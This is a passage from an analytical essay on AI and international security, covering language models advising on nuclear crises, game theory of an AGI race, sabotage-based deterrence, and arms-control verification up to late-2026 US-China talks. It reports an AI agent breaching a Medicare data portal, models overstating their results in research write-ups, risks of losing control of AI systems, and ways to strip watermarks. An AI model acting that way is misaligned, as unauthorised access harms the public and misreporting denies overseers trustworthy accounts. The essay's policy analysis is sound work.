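Consistency doesn't make a model safe, though. Gemini was the most consistent model in these crises, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of answers. A model may also show restraint in one area but not in another. Claude never recommended nuclear use, but it advised against arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models did.

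Nuclear threats may be a more realistic concern than nuclear strikes. The models recommended threats in 8 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the model. Officials who often see a nuclear threat listed as a reasonable option might come to regard it as routine, although nobody has tested this on them.

Different tiers of AI could also make each other's mistakes worse. If a narrow warning system misreads a satellite signal, a language model that summarises its reports could present the doubtful reading as certain. An official with ten minutes to decide might then treat the two systems' outputs as independent evidence, even though both depend on the same misreading. Asking a second language model wouldn't help if it used the same report. It would be safer to show the official the original reading, the warning system's error rate and whether any other sensor had detected a launch.

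## Would AGI upset the balance between nuclear powers?

AGI probably wouldn't make a large, well-hidden nuclear arsenal useless. But a government that wrongly expects a rival's AGI to do so might attack first, even before anyone has built such a system.

### Automated arms production

Gubrud expected automation to make equally strong rivals more dangerous to each other. His main example in *Nanotechnology and International Security* was manufacturing by replicators, tiny machines that build copies of themselves, but he applied the argument to any arms industry that advanced AI had fully automated. In an ordinary arms race, a country that starts a month late loses a month's output. If the factories can also build more factories, the delay compounds. When capacity doubles every *T* hours, a country that starts *d* hours late is behind by a factor of

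2^(*d*/*T*).

Gubrud thought a replicator might copy itself in 15 minutes, so a country that started an hour late would be outnumbered 16 to one. An advantage of only a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack. Each side would therefore have reason to start building in secret, and to strike if the other found out. A superpower with a large arsenal of older weapons might also attack a rival that was catching up fast.

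A country with as many weapons as its rival would still be vulnerable to a first strike. No borders separate opposing forces on the high seas or in space, and the more weapons both sides put there, the closer each weapon is to an enemy one. An attacker that fired everywhere at once could destroy much of the other force before the order to fire back arrived. Gubrud also expected swarms of small sensors to make missile submarines impossible to hide.

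This argument depends on a very short doubling time. Nobody has built a replicator of this kind, and an AGI running ordinary factories would still need ore, machine tools and power stations. If an arms industry doubled every year, a country that started a month early would be only about 6 percent ahead, and a lead that small is little reason to start a war.

Gubrud doubted that any country would gain a decisive lead. The cost of reaching a technology early rises steeply, so even a huge programme might gain only a few years. Politicians would also hesitate to attack a large nuclear arsenal, and threatened countries could build more warheads. He estimated that the United States could produce hundreds of thousands with conventional technology. His view has some historical support, since only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't attack the Soviet Union to keep its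 monopoly. But Gubrud thought rivals would fear a decisive lead even if no country could gain one, and that this fear was the most compelling reason to expect an arms race.

### Five problems, not all of them about AGI

Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, gave a U.S. Senate subcommittee a more recent list of dangers, based on work at RAND:

1. A decisive weapon appears suddenly, such as a system so good at finding software flaws that it cripples an enemy in a single cyberattack.
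2. AGI shifts the balance of power as armed forces adopt it, for example by helping those who search more than those who hide.
3. Non-experts learn to make weapons that can kill large numbers of people, because AI explains each step.
4. An AI system acts with enough independence to count as an actor in its own right.
5. The race to build AGI raises tension between countries and perhaps leads to war.

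Only the second problem, in its full form, seems to need AGI. A narrow system might produce a decisive weapon, and a foundation model that knows enough biology could teach a non-expert. Governments can also race towards AGI, and frighten each other by doing so, even if nobody ever reaches it.

Agents running on existing models already act independently enough to get into systems they shouldn't. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The government didn't learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said its direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

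A breach like this shows how an agent could cause an international incident that no government ordered, though it isn't evidence that the agent had aims of its own. Australia is an American ally and was not in a crisis with Washington. But if an American company's agent broke into a Chinese military network during a standoff over Taiwan, Beijing might have only hours to decide whether Washington was responsible, and it would have little reason to believe a denial.

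*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers that differ on which of these dangers matters most. In one, the political scientist James Fearon judges the first two too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or a pre-emptive attack. He worries more about the third. If AGI let anyone design and release a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, he argues, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. The United States and China would both want to prevent that, which gives them a reason to cooperate even while they compete.

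### Would the first country to AGI stay ahead?

The case for racing assumes that the winner would keep its advantage. The earlier growth calculation showed that a lead of a few months would become decisive only if AI greatly sped up its own improvement. There is now some direct evidence on how much AI research AI systems can do.

OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that when researchers gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46 percent without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates varied widely by type of work, with 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

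A research project involves many such tasks in sequence. If a project requires five and the agent has a 46 percent chance of completing each, the agent will finish the project unaided about 2 percent of the time. At March's success rate, it would have finished 0.06 percent of the time. Researchers can step in when a task fails, so agents can save them a lot of time well before they can complete projects alone.

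In a harder test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though they already knew of the human method.

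AI therefore seems to do much of the routine work of AI research, but so far it is poor at finding important new methods. That probably isn't enough to make a six-month lead permanent. But the agents' success rate doubled in seven months, so this conclusion could soon be out of date. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr gives another reason to doubt that a lead would last. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to reach some fields years before others, so no country would gain command of everything at once. His argument is plausible for national power as a whole, but less reassuring about a single sharp advance, such as breaking a rival's cipher.

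Amodei made the best-known case for keeping a lead in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He wanted a coalition of democracies to obtain powerful AI first and use it to achieve "robust military superiority", while sharing the benefits with countries that support the coalition. He hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", making permanent the moment when democracy seemed to have won the Cold War. A comfortable lead might also let a careful developer pause to test a dangerous system without being overtaken. Amodei has an interest in this argument because he runs a company that would build such systems, but the worry that an authoritarian government might get them first doesn't depend on that interest.

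In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that racing to build superintelligence would be self-defeating even if, as they assume for argument's sake, it would bring military dominance. A project that could neutralize China's nuclear deterrent would threaten China's survival and give it a reason to attack first. Dominance would also require a very sudden jump in ability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and developers are most likely to lose control during a sudden jump. Finally, whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. This would make a coup easier, so an American victory might end American democracy, which the race was supposed to protect.

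This is a strong objection to seeking dominance, but a weaker one to seeking a modest lead. A coalition that stays a few months ahead and leaves its rivals' nuclear deterrents alone gives them much less reason to attack. But the rivals would have to believe that the coalition intended to stop there.

### The race as a game

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two countries each decide whether to race to AGI or hold back. Racing alone is worth 4, joint restraint is worth 3 to each, joint racing is worth 2 to each, and holding back alone is worth 1. Suppose any race, even by one country, has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe that leaves both with 0. Every outcome except joint restraint is then worth, on average, its original value multiplied by (1 − *p*).

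| Outcome for one country | *p* = 0 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| It holds back alone | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

When *p* is below ¼, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did.

When *p* is above ¼, 4(1 − *p*) is less than 3, so a country that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too. Joint restraint becomes an equilibrium, meaning neither country can gain by changing its choice alone. But 2(1 − *p*) is still more than 1 − *p*, so joint racing is also an equilibrium, and two sensible governments could end up in either.

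Which one they reach depends on trust. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is the better choice when

*q* > (1 − *p*)/(3*p*).

The country must be at least 78 percent sure that its rival will hold back if *p* is 0.3, but only 33 percent sure if *p* is 0.5. Each side needs less assurance when the race is more dangerous, so even imperfect verification could help.

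One optimistic government can spoil this. Suppose it puts the chance of disaster, *p*, at 10 percent while its rival puts it at 40 percent. The optimist races whatever the rival does. The rival then also does better by racing, with an expected payoff of 1.2 instead of 0.6. It would hold back only if it thought that joining in would raise the chance of disaster above 70 percent.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, found the same two situations with a more general model. In their model, one of two countries is certain to develop AGI, and each chooses between a careful pace and a faster one with fewer precautions. Arriving first is worth *A* and arriving second is worth *B*. Two countries at the same pace have equal chances of arriving first, but a careful country facing a faster one has only a chance *x*,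 which is below ½. If either speeds up, both pay a cost *c* for the added risk. The result is a prisoner's dilemma when

(½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country gains by speeding up alone. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.3, the gain is 1.6, so a cost of 1 won't stop the race. If the loser can quickly copy the winner's system, and this raises *B*, the value of coming second, to 6, the gain falls to 0.8 and joint caution becomes an equilibrium at the same cost. Easy copying can therefore make restraint easier, even though it frustrates a government that wants a lasting lead.

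Abraham and colleagues also let the race run for many rounds. If each round passes without AGI with probability *s*, and countries keep the same pace throughout, joint caution is stable when

((1 − *s*)/*s*) × ((½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

Here *C* is what a careful country gains in each round while its rival is also careful, and *F* is what it would gain by speeding up alone. When AGI is far away, *s* is close to 1 and the left side is close to zero, so even a small reward for caution is enough. As AGI gets nearer, the reward has to grow. At present, companies usually earn more by releasing a better model sooner, so *C* − *F* may well be negative.

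Katzke and Futerman call the version with two equilibria a trust dilemma and think it describes superintelligence. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. These payoffs reflect their view that even the winner of a race would be in great danger. A government confident that it could control the system would value winning alone much more highly and would be back in a prisoner's dilemma.

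How likely catastrophe must be for restraint to be the better choice therefore depends on how much more racing alone is worth than joint restraint. In the first game, racing alone was worth 4 and joint restraint 3, so the chance of catastrophe had to exceed 25 percent. If racing alone were worth only 3.1, a chance of about 3 percent would be enough.

Great danger doesn't guarantee restraint either. Katzke and Futerman describe an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the government considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. To hold back, it would need a reason to think China less likely to build.

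Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also lets countries damage each other's projects. In his single-round game, cooperation between the United States and China produces the most economic growth, but both choose sabotage. Adding decisive weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when he adds shared dangers that accumulate, such as misuse and loss of control. His result for repeated rounds is less hopeful than the RAND report's and suggests that repetition alone doesn't lead to restraint.

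### Could AGI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

These games assume that reaching AGI first is very valuable. Fearon argues that it would be worth much less against a country with nuclear weapons. Before 1945, a country had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, but a country with nuclear weapons can destroy them even while its own army is losing. North Korea has about 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, but no great power can safely invade it. An AGI that made the American economy several times larger wouldn't make an invasion safe.

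Fearon compares a war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid the stronger one. AGI would change this only if it made possible a first strike that destroys nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

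An attacker attempting a disarming first strike would face the difficulty described earlier with mobile launchers, and also with submarines, bombers and buried weapons. To have a 95 percent chance of destroying all 100 of a set of separately hidden weapons, the attacker would need a 99.95 percent chance of destroying each one, assuming each attack succeeds or fails independently. Thousands of machines would have to work correctly on their first full-scale use, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack. An AGI might estimate a high probability of success, but a president would have no way to check the estimate.

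The defender could also respond, even without AGI of its own. Besides using decoys, it could move its weapons at random and cut its command networks off from the internet. Fearon relays a suggestion that countries could put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Superior and Baikal, beyond the reach of enemy navies. Against a very good missile defence, a country might smuggle small nuclear weapons into the enemy's territory in advance. He admits that such measures could be dangerous as well as expensive. A bomb hidden in a foreign port would preserve deterrence, but someone could lose it or set it off by mistake.

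Critics reply that nuclear weapons might protect a country only temporarily. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a country without comparable AI couldn't improve its nuclear forces fast enough to keep them safe. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* similarly argues that AI-assisted research could let an attacker design and field the weapons needed for a successful first strike. If the attacker's research ran ten times faster than the defender's, each new decoy the defender developed might be obsolete before it was ready.

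This objection is most serious for North Korea and Pakistan, which have small arsenals and no leading AI developers. It is weaker for China, whose developers are only months behind, and for Russia, which has thousands of warheads. The attacker would still have to build and deploy its new weapons, and a large deployment would be hard to hide. Fearon is probably right about the large arsenals for the near future, but his argument is less secure if one country stays far ahead in AI for many years.

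As with submarine detection, even a false belief about AGI could be dangerous. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who wrote another of the papers, argues that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for stability than its actual progress. He thinks the most likely route to war is a preventive attack, in which a country strikes now because it expects to be much weaker later.

Exercises at RAND give some evidence for this. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the same imaginary crisis, in which participants had to advise the American president. They first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Later, an American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive action. Those who worried more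 about safety were more willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China. The exercises can't establish whether participants' beliefs about AGI led to their recommendations, since people who already favoured confrontation may have been more willing to believe that AGI would give a decisive lead.

Expectations aren't enough to start a war, though, because the attacker must also think an attack would work and have acceptable consequences. Mueller points out that China might prefer to let American companies do the expensive work, steal what it can, and then put the technology to better use. In that case, attacking American laboratories would only destroy what it hoped to copy. Mueller is less reassuring about small attacks, because nobody would believe a threat of nuclear retaliation for a corrupted training run, and the victim might not know who had done it.

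### Threatening to sabotage rivals

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a strategy on such attacks in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. According to *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the post that announced the strategy, a race to superintelligence endangers everyone if the leader loses control of the system, and endangers the leader's rivals if it keeps control.

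Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that rivals will sabotage a state's bid for an AI monopoly before it succeeds. They might quietly spoil a training run. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also describes cyberattacks on data centres and the bombing of the chips and power supplies that training needs. If every great power expects this response, none should try to seize a monopoly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's strategy also includes keeping chips and dangerous abilities away from terrorists and staying competitive in AI.

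Sabotaging a rival's AGI project is much easier than a disarming nuclear strike, because the attacker only has to delay the project. A large data centre can't be moved or hidden, and it stops working without electricity. However, a short delay may not help the attacker much. If an attack sets the leader back four months and the attacker was six months behind, the attacker is still two months behind and may now be at war.

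Mazarr thinks the strategy would make war more likely. No event marks when a project becomes intolerable, so each country would have to judge a rival's secret research from incomplete intelligence. It would also have to act early, because a rival that reached superintelligence might be able to block the attack. He and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He also argues that the strategy works in the opposite way to mutual assured destruction, which kept the peace during the Cold War because neither side could gain by striking first. This strategy depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

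He doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hitting hundreds may be too strict a test, since disabling a few of the largest sites could slow a training run considerably. The lack of a clear threshold is a harder problem, because a threat deters only if the other side knows what would trigger it, and governments can't yet agree on what AGI is.

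### Riding out an attack

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to survive the transition to AGI, whoever develops it first. The strategy doesn't aim to win the race or slow it down. They want to make the American AI industry harder to cripple and to develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly. The idea comes from the Cold War, when each superpower built nuclear forces that could survive an attack.

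Mazarr offers a related plan called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would improve its intelligence about the other's progress. The United States would keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind. Most importantly, it would protect its power grids, computer networks and other essential services, and prepare to keep them running if they are damaged. These preparations would help against terrorists and escaped AI systems as well as foreign governments.

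Protecting AI facilities is expensive, and governments have to pay for most of it before they know whether they will need it. Mueller's paper on preventing attacks lists air defences, concealment, stronger buildings and duplicate facilities. Stricter security and duplicated equipment could slow the AI research they are supposed to protect. An attacker can also choose the weakest point, so a country might bury its data centres and still lose months of work because someone bribed an engineer or damaged a transformer.

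A rival could see these preparations as threatening, because a protected data centre can keep training models through an attack, which a government would want if it planned to race for dominance. Resilience also does not stop a foreign laboratory from losing control of its system. But if the feared breakthrough never comes, resilience will have been a safer choice than sabotage, because the country will have overspent on protection when it may otherwise have started a war.

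### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that the most dangerous period is before AGI, when governments can't tell what their rivals have or intend. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to repeated crises. A faster race would shorten that period if governments could see enough of each other's progress, for example through published test results and the size of training runs.

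She also expects AGI to help once it arrives. It could simulate how a blockade or sanctions might play out and warn leaders about reactions they hadn't considered. If rival governments used compatible simulations, they might agree on which moves were likely to lead to war, even if they disagreed about other things.

Fearon's doubts about prediction apply here. Nobody has data on wars between countries with AGI, so leaders would find it hard to tell a good forecast from a misleading one. A simulation shared by two governments could also be wrong, and both might then feel safe taking a step that led to war.

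Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, objects to speed itself, arguing in the same collection that competition already leads companies to cut corners. He writes that some companies had held finished models back for many months two years earlier, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks. Testers' greater experience explains some of the change, but he thinks competition does too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. A faster race would increase this pressure and give each side more reason to hide the progress that Kreps wants rivals to see.

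Kreps acknowledges that a government might conceal its work to gain a temporary advantage, and she hopes that transparency can grow in small steps. But developing AGI faster helps only if its arrival makes clear what rivals can do. The dispute over Brockman's "AGI era" suggests that it might not, and foreign governments learned little about OpenAI's unreleased models from his announcement. If the uncertainty continues after companies say they have built AGI, going faster won't end it sooner, and officials will have less time to understand each model before the next appears.

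## Why do controls that suit one tier fail at another?

A government can police an agreement only if it can recognise a rival's breach, and the rival will allow inspections only if they don't reveal too much else. AI agreements are hard to police at every tier, though for different reasons. The owner of a weapon that uses narrow AI can change its software after the inspectors leave. Labels on generated content work only if people leave them in place. Size limits on foundation models go out of date, and a project to build AGI may look like an ordinary company's next product.

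### What inspectors can see, and what they expose

In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why states have managed to limit some weapons technologies and not others. One property that matters is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. The other is integration, or how deeply the technology is built into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses are hard to tell apart, and if the technology is also deeply integrated, closer inspection reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

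| | Few sectors use it | Many sectors use it |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognise | Long-range missiles in silos | Warships and military aircraft |
| Military use is hard to recognise | Uranium enrichment | AI and cyber tools |

Vaynman and Volpe place foundation models in a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is used throughout the armed forces and the economy. Uranium enrichment is easier to police, even though the same machines can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb, because inspectors inside a plant learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft. Inspectors checking a foundation model might need its algorithms, its training data and details of how the armed forces use it, which could expose other military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI agency modelled on the International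 Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

An invented example shows how the two properties combine. Suppose an agreement is worth 100 units to a country. If inspectors must enter 10 enrichment plants and each visit exposes secrets worth 2 units, the country loses 20 units and the agreement is still worth signing. If they must enter 500 data centres and each visit exposes secrets worth 5 units, the country loses 2,500 units and will refuse, even if it very much wants its rivals to hold back.

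Governments can sometimes make a technology easier to recognise. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos to protect them from attack, while space agencies kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground because these could carry more. These choices made the missiles easier to tell apart from space rockets, although nobody made the choices for the sake of arms control.

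Vaynman and Volpe want the leading AI states and companies to do something similar on purpose, through an "AI cartel". Members would give military AI distinct hardware, separate networks or a digital mark, and let auditors check for these features. Other countries would have to follow the same rules to receive advanced military AI from members. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of countries that export nuclear technology, works similarly. It barred India from sensitive purchases until 2008.

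Marking is a weak control because it identifies only the systems whose owners apply the mark. An inspector who finds a marked system knows it is military, but an unmarked one could be civilian or a military system whose owner is cheating. Separate military models would also probably be worse than the commercial ones the Pentagon uses now. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the cartel would work only if the gain from cheating were small and short-lived. They expect the incentive to cheat to be too strong if the first country to reach AGI could eliminate its rivals.

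### Narrow AI: rules for autonomous weapons

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts has until the treaty's review conference in November 2026 to work out elements of an agreement. The group decides by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Support is much broader in the UN General Assembly, where 166 countries voted in December 2024 to hold further consultations and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

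Governments disagree about which weapons count as autonomous. Pentagon policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. China's 2018 position paper listed five characteristics, including no human control at any stage and no way to switch the weapon off. Few armies would want a weapon they couldn't switch off, so a ban based on China's list would leave almost every real weapon legal.

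Even with an agreed definition, inspectors would struggle to apply it. For example, some small attack drones in Ukraine have software that steers them through the final approach. The same airframe, camera and chip could be used whether a pilot or the software selects the target. The difference may be a single setting that the owner could change in minutes.

Inspectors could record a hash of the approved software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that the drone carried the approved version on the day of the visit, but not what it will carry next week. Inspectors would learn more by reading the software, but they might also learn what the drone looks for, which would help an enemy build decoys.

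Narrow AI is also widely used in civilian life. A drone that monitors crops needs only small changes to scout for an army, and Vaynman and Volpe think AI could cut the time for such conversions from months to hours. Some narrow systems, such as a classifier for submarine sounds, have hardly any civilian use. Integration with the civilian economy doesn't complicate controls on them, but inspection would reveal what a navy most wants to hide.

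Gubrud, who wrote the 1997 paper on nanotechnology, proposed a way around this with the physicist Jürgen Altmann in 2013. Armed forces would keep a sealed record of each attack, including what the operator saw and did, and give only its hash to a treaty organisation. If someone later alleged that a weapon had acted alone, investigators could request the record and use the hash to check that nobody had altered it. Armed forces would reveal nothing about attacks that nobody questioned. But the record would show only that a person had approved the target, so an officer who spends 20 seconds on each name would still comply.

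Rules about a weapon's effects are easier to check than rules about its software. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people, and limiting where and for how long others may operate and what kinds of objects they may target. An attack on people in a town leaves witnesses and wreckage. This evidence can show that the weapon struck somewhere the rules prohibited, though it may not prove that the weapon chose its own target.

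### Generative AI: labels that people can remove

Governments have mostly tried to control generated content by labelling it. China has required visible labels and hidden marks in files since September 2025. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of generative systems to mark their output in a form that computers can detect. Neither rule requires separating military from civilian content, which would be practically impossible for a picture or a paragraph.

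One kind of mark is a signed record attached to the file that states which tool made it and who edited it. The signature is very hard to forge, but the record is easy to remove, because a screenshot of the picture doesn't carry it.

A watermark is instead part of the content. In a method for text that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, software divides the vocabulary into two groups before each word, using a rule that an outsider can't guess, and makes the model favour one group. Someone who knows the rule can count the favoured words. If the groups are equal, an ordinary passage of 200 words should contain about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of

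√(200 × ½ × ½) ≈ 7.

If a marked passage contains 140, that count is nearly six standard deviations above the average. Ordinary text would score that high about once in 100 million passages.

If someone uses another program to replace half the words, the count falls to about 120, which ordinary text would reach about once in 350 passages. A platform that treated 120 as proof would wrongly flag nearly 3,000 of every million human-written posts.

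Open-weight models make evasion even easier. The software that runs a model usually adds the watermark, and anyone who downloads the weights can run them with different software. Pierre Fernandez and colleagues pointed out in *The Stable Signature* (2023) that users of the open image generator Stable Diffusion could turn off its watermark by disabling one line of code. Fernandez's team trained the model itself to produce watermarked images, which is harder to undo, but someone with the weights can still retrain the model to remove the watermark.

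Labelling laws work best on companies with customers and assets within a government's reach. They can reduce casual deception, but a foreign intelligence service has no reason to comply. Digitally signing authentic material may be more useful. If a foreign ministry signs all its videos, journalists have a reason to doubt an unsigned one that shows the minister declaring war.

### Foundation models: limits that go out of date

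The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for developers of "general-purpose AI models", roughly the same as foundation models. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to document how they built them, give information to companies that build on them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also test for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

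These duties are enforceable because companies want to sell in Europe and fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The AI Act avoids the dead zone by excluding AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. European regulators can demand documents about a chatbot because they have no authority over an air force's use of it. An arms control agreement would have to cover those excluded uses.

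Outsiders can't tell what a model is for, so a compute threshold relies on a quantity instead, the amount of computation used to train the model. Large training runs need large data centres, so a developer can't easily hide a run far above the threshold. But compute is only a proxy for danger, and the relation between the two changes.

American export rules for computers had the same problem in the 1990s. According to *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, the United States first defined a "high-performance computer" as one that could do 195 million theoretical operations a second. Ordinary computers soon passed that speed, and officials had to raise the limit six times within a decade. In 1999, Apple advertised a desktop computer with pictures of tanks because the American government classed it as a weapon. By 2002, the limit for exports to countries such as China and Russia was 190,000 million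 operations a second, nearly a thousand times the original figure. Meanwhile, the rules became less effective at keeping computing power from America's adversaries. The review calls this "governance misspecification", in which a law targets a stand-in that no longer matches the law's purpose.

Limits on AI training could become outdated faster. Chip performance in the 1990s doubled roughly every 18 months, so six revisions in a decade meant about one per doubling. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, doubling every five or six months. Regulators would have to revise a threshold about twice a year to keep it equally up to date.

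A fixed compute threshold also becomes both too broad and too narrow over time. After three years of fourfold annual growth, the largest models use 64 times as much compute, so a limit that once applied only to the leaders covers many ordinary models. Meanwhile, developers learn to train models with less compute. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that first took 10^25 operations would take less than a twentieth as much three years later, so a model could have the ability that worried legislators and stay well below the limit.

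The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its abilities or number of users. This is better than a fixed threshold, but it requires the judgements that a fixed threshold was meant to avoid. A court can settle disputes about those judgements within one legal system, but rival governments have no court that both would trust with their most advanced models.

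### AGI: would a superintelligence project stand out?

Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but think a treaty against building superintelligence could. They expect such a project to need the largest data centres, which satellites can see. Until the system exists, no bank or hospital depends on it, so inspecting the project would expose little of the wider economy. Countries could reduce the exposure further by keeping the computers used for training apart from those that run military AI. Drones, automated hacking and AI that designs biological weapons would need separate agreements.

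Inspection may not have to be perfect if the AI race is a trust dilemma. With the payoffs in one such model, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 percent likely to do the same. Satellites, whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could each supply part of that confidence. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma instead, catching cheats matters much more.

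The main objection is that a superintelligence would probably develop from ordinary frontier models. Vaynman and Volpe expect civilian and military AGI to use the same underlying systems. A company could use the same building, chips and staff to train its next commercial model or a superintelligence, and might not know in advance which it was building. Banks and ministries would already be using earlier versions. Katzke and Futerman's own treaty would apply to projects that develop frontier general-purpose systems, so it would cover the main products of several of the world's most valuable companies, and inspectors would be checking an industry rather than an isolated project.

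Size would still help if only one or two sites were large enough, but it helps less as more companies build very large data centres for paying customers. Katzke and Futerman also concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many smaller sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power needed. Better algorithms are already doing this for a given level of ability, though the largest training runs keep growing.

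Technical checks might reveal what a data centre is doing without exposing everything in it. Yonadav Shavit proposed one in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were working on, and the developer would keep a record of its training runs. Inspectors would pick some chips and check that their snapshots matched the record. If a forbidden run uses a share *f* of a country's chips and inspectors check *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one chip from that run is

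1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If a training run uses 1 percent of a country's chips, inspectors who check 300 chips at random have a 95 percent chance of detecting it, whether the country has 100,000 chips or 10 million. But inspectors can sample only the chips they know about. A country with hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips could use those instead, so export controls that push buyers into the black market may make later verification harder.

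The method would also have to cover the use of existing models as well as training. If thousands of copies of a model are doing AI research, their activity may look much like that of customers' agents writing software. A treaty that counted only training runs could miss this feedback loop until it produced a better model.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed on broad principles and channels for talks, but not on inspections. When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to both governments. This was easy to agree on because neither wanted to hand the decision to a machine, but it was a clear statement on a narrow subject.

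Contacts between China and the US became more regular in 2026. Xi and President Trump agreed in May to start a government dialogue on AI, according to People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026). The first session was part of trade talks in September, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a further round for November and a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

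The U.S. and Chinese governments published nearly identical texts in September, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House described a dialogue on "Super Intelligence (SI)", Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind, while China's State Council called it a dialogue on AI. CBS News reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use the American term, but the Chinese text does not use it. A later agreement limiting "super intelligence" could therefore apply to every drone with a camera or only to systems that far exceed human abilities, depending on the reader.

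Their accounts differed more after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said he and Xi had agreed to work out joint AI safety measures, according to the Russian news agency RIA Novosti. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two had discussed superintelligence without defining it.

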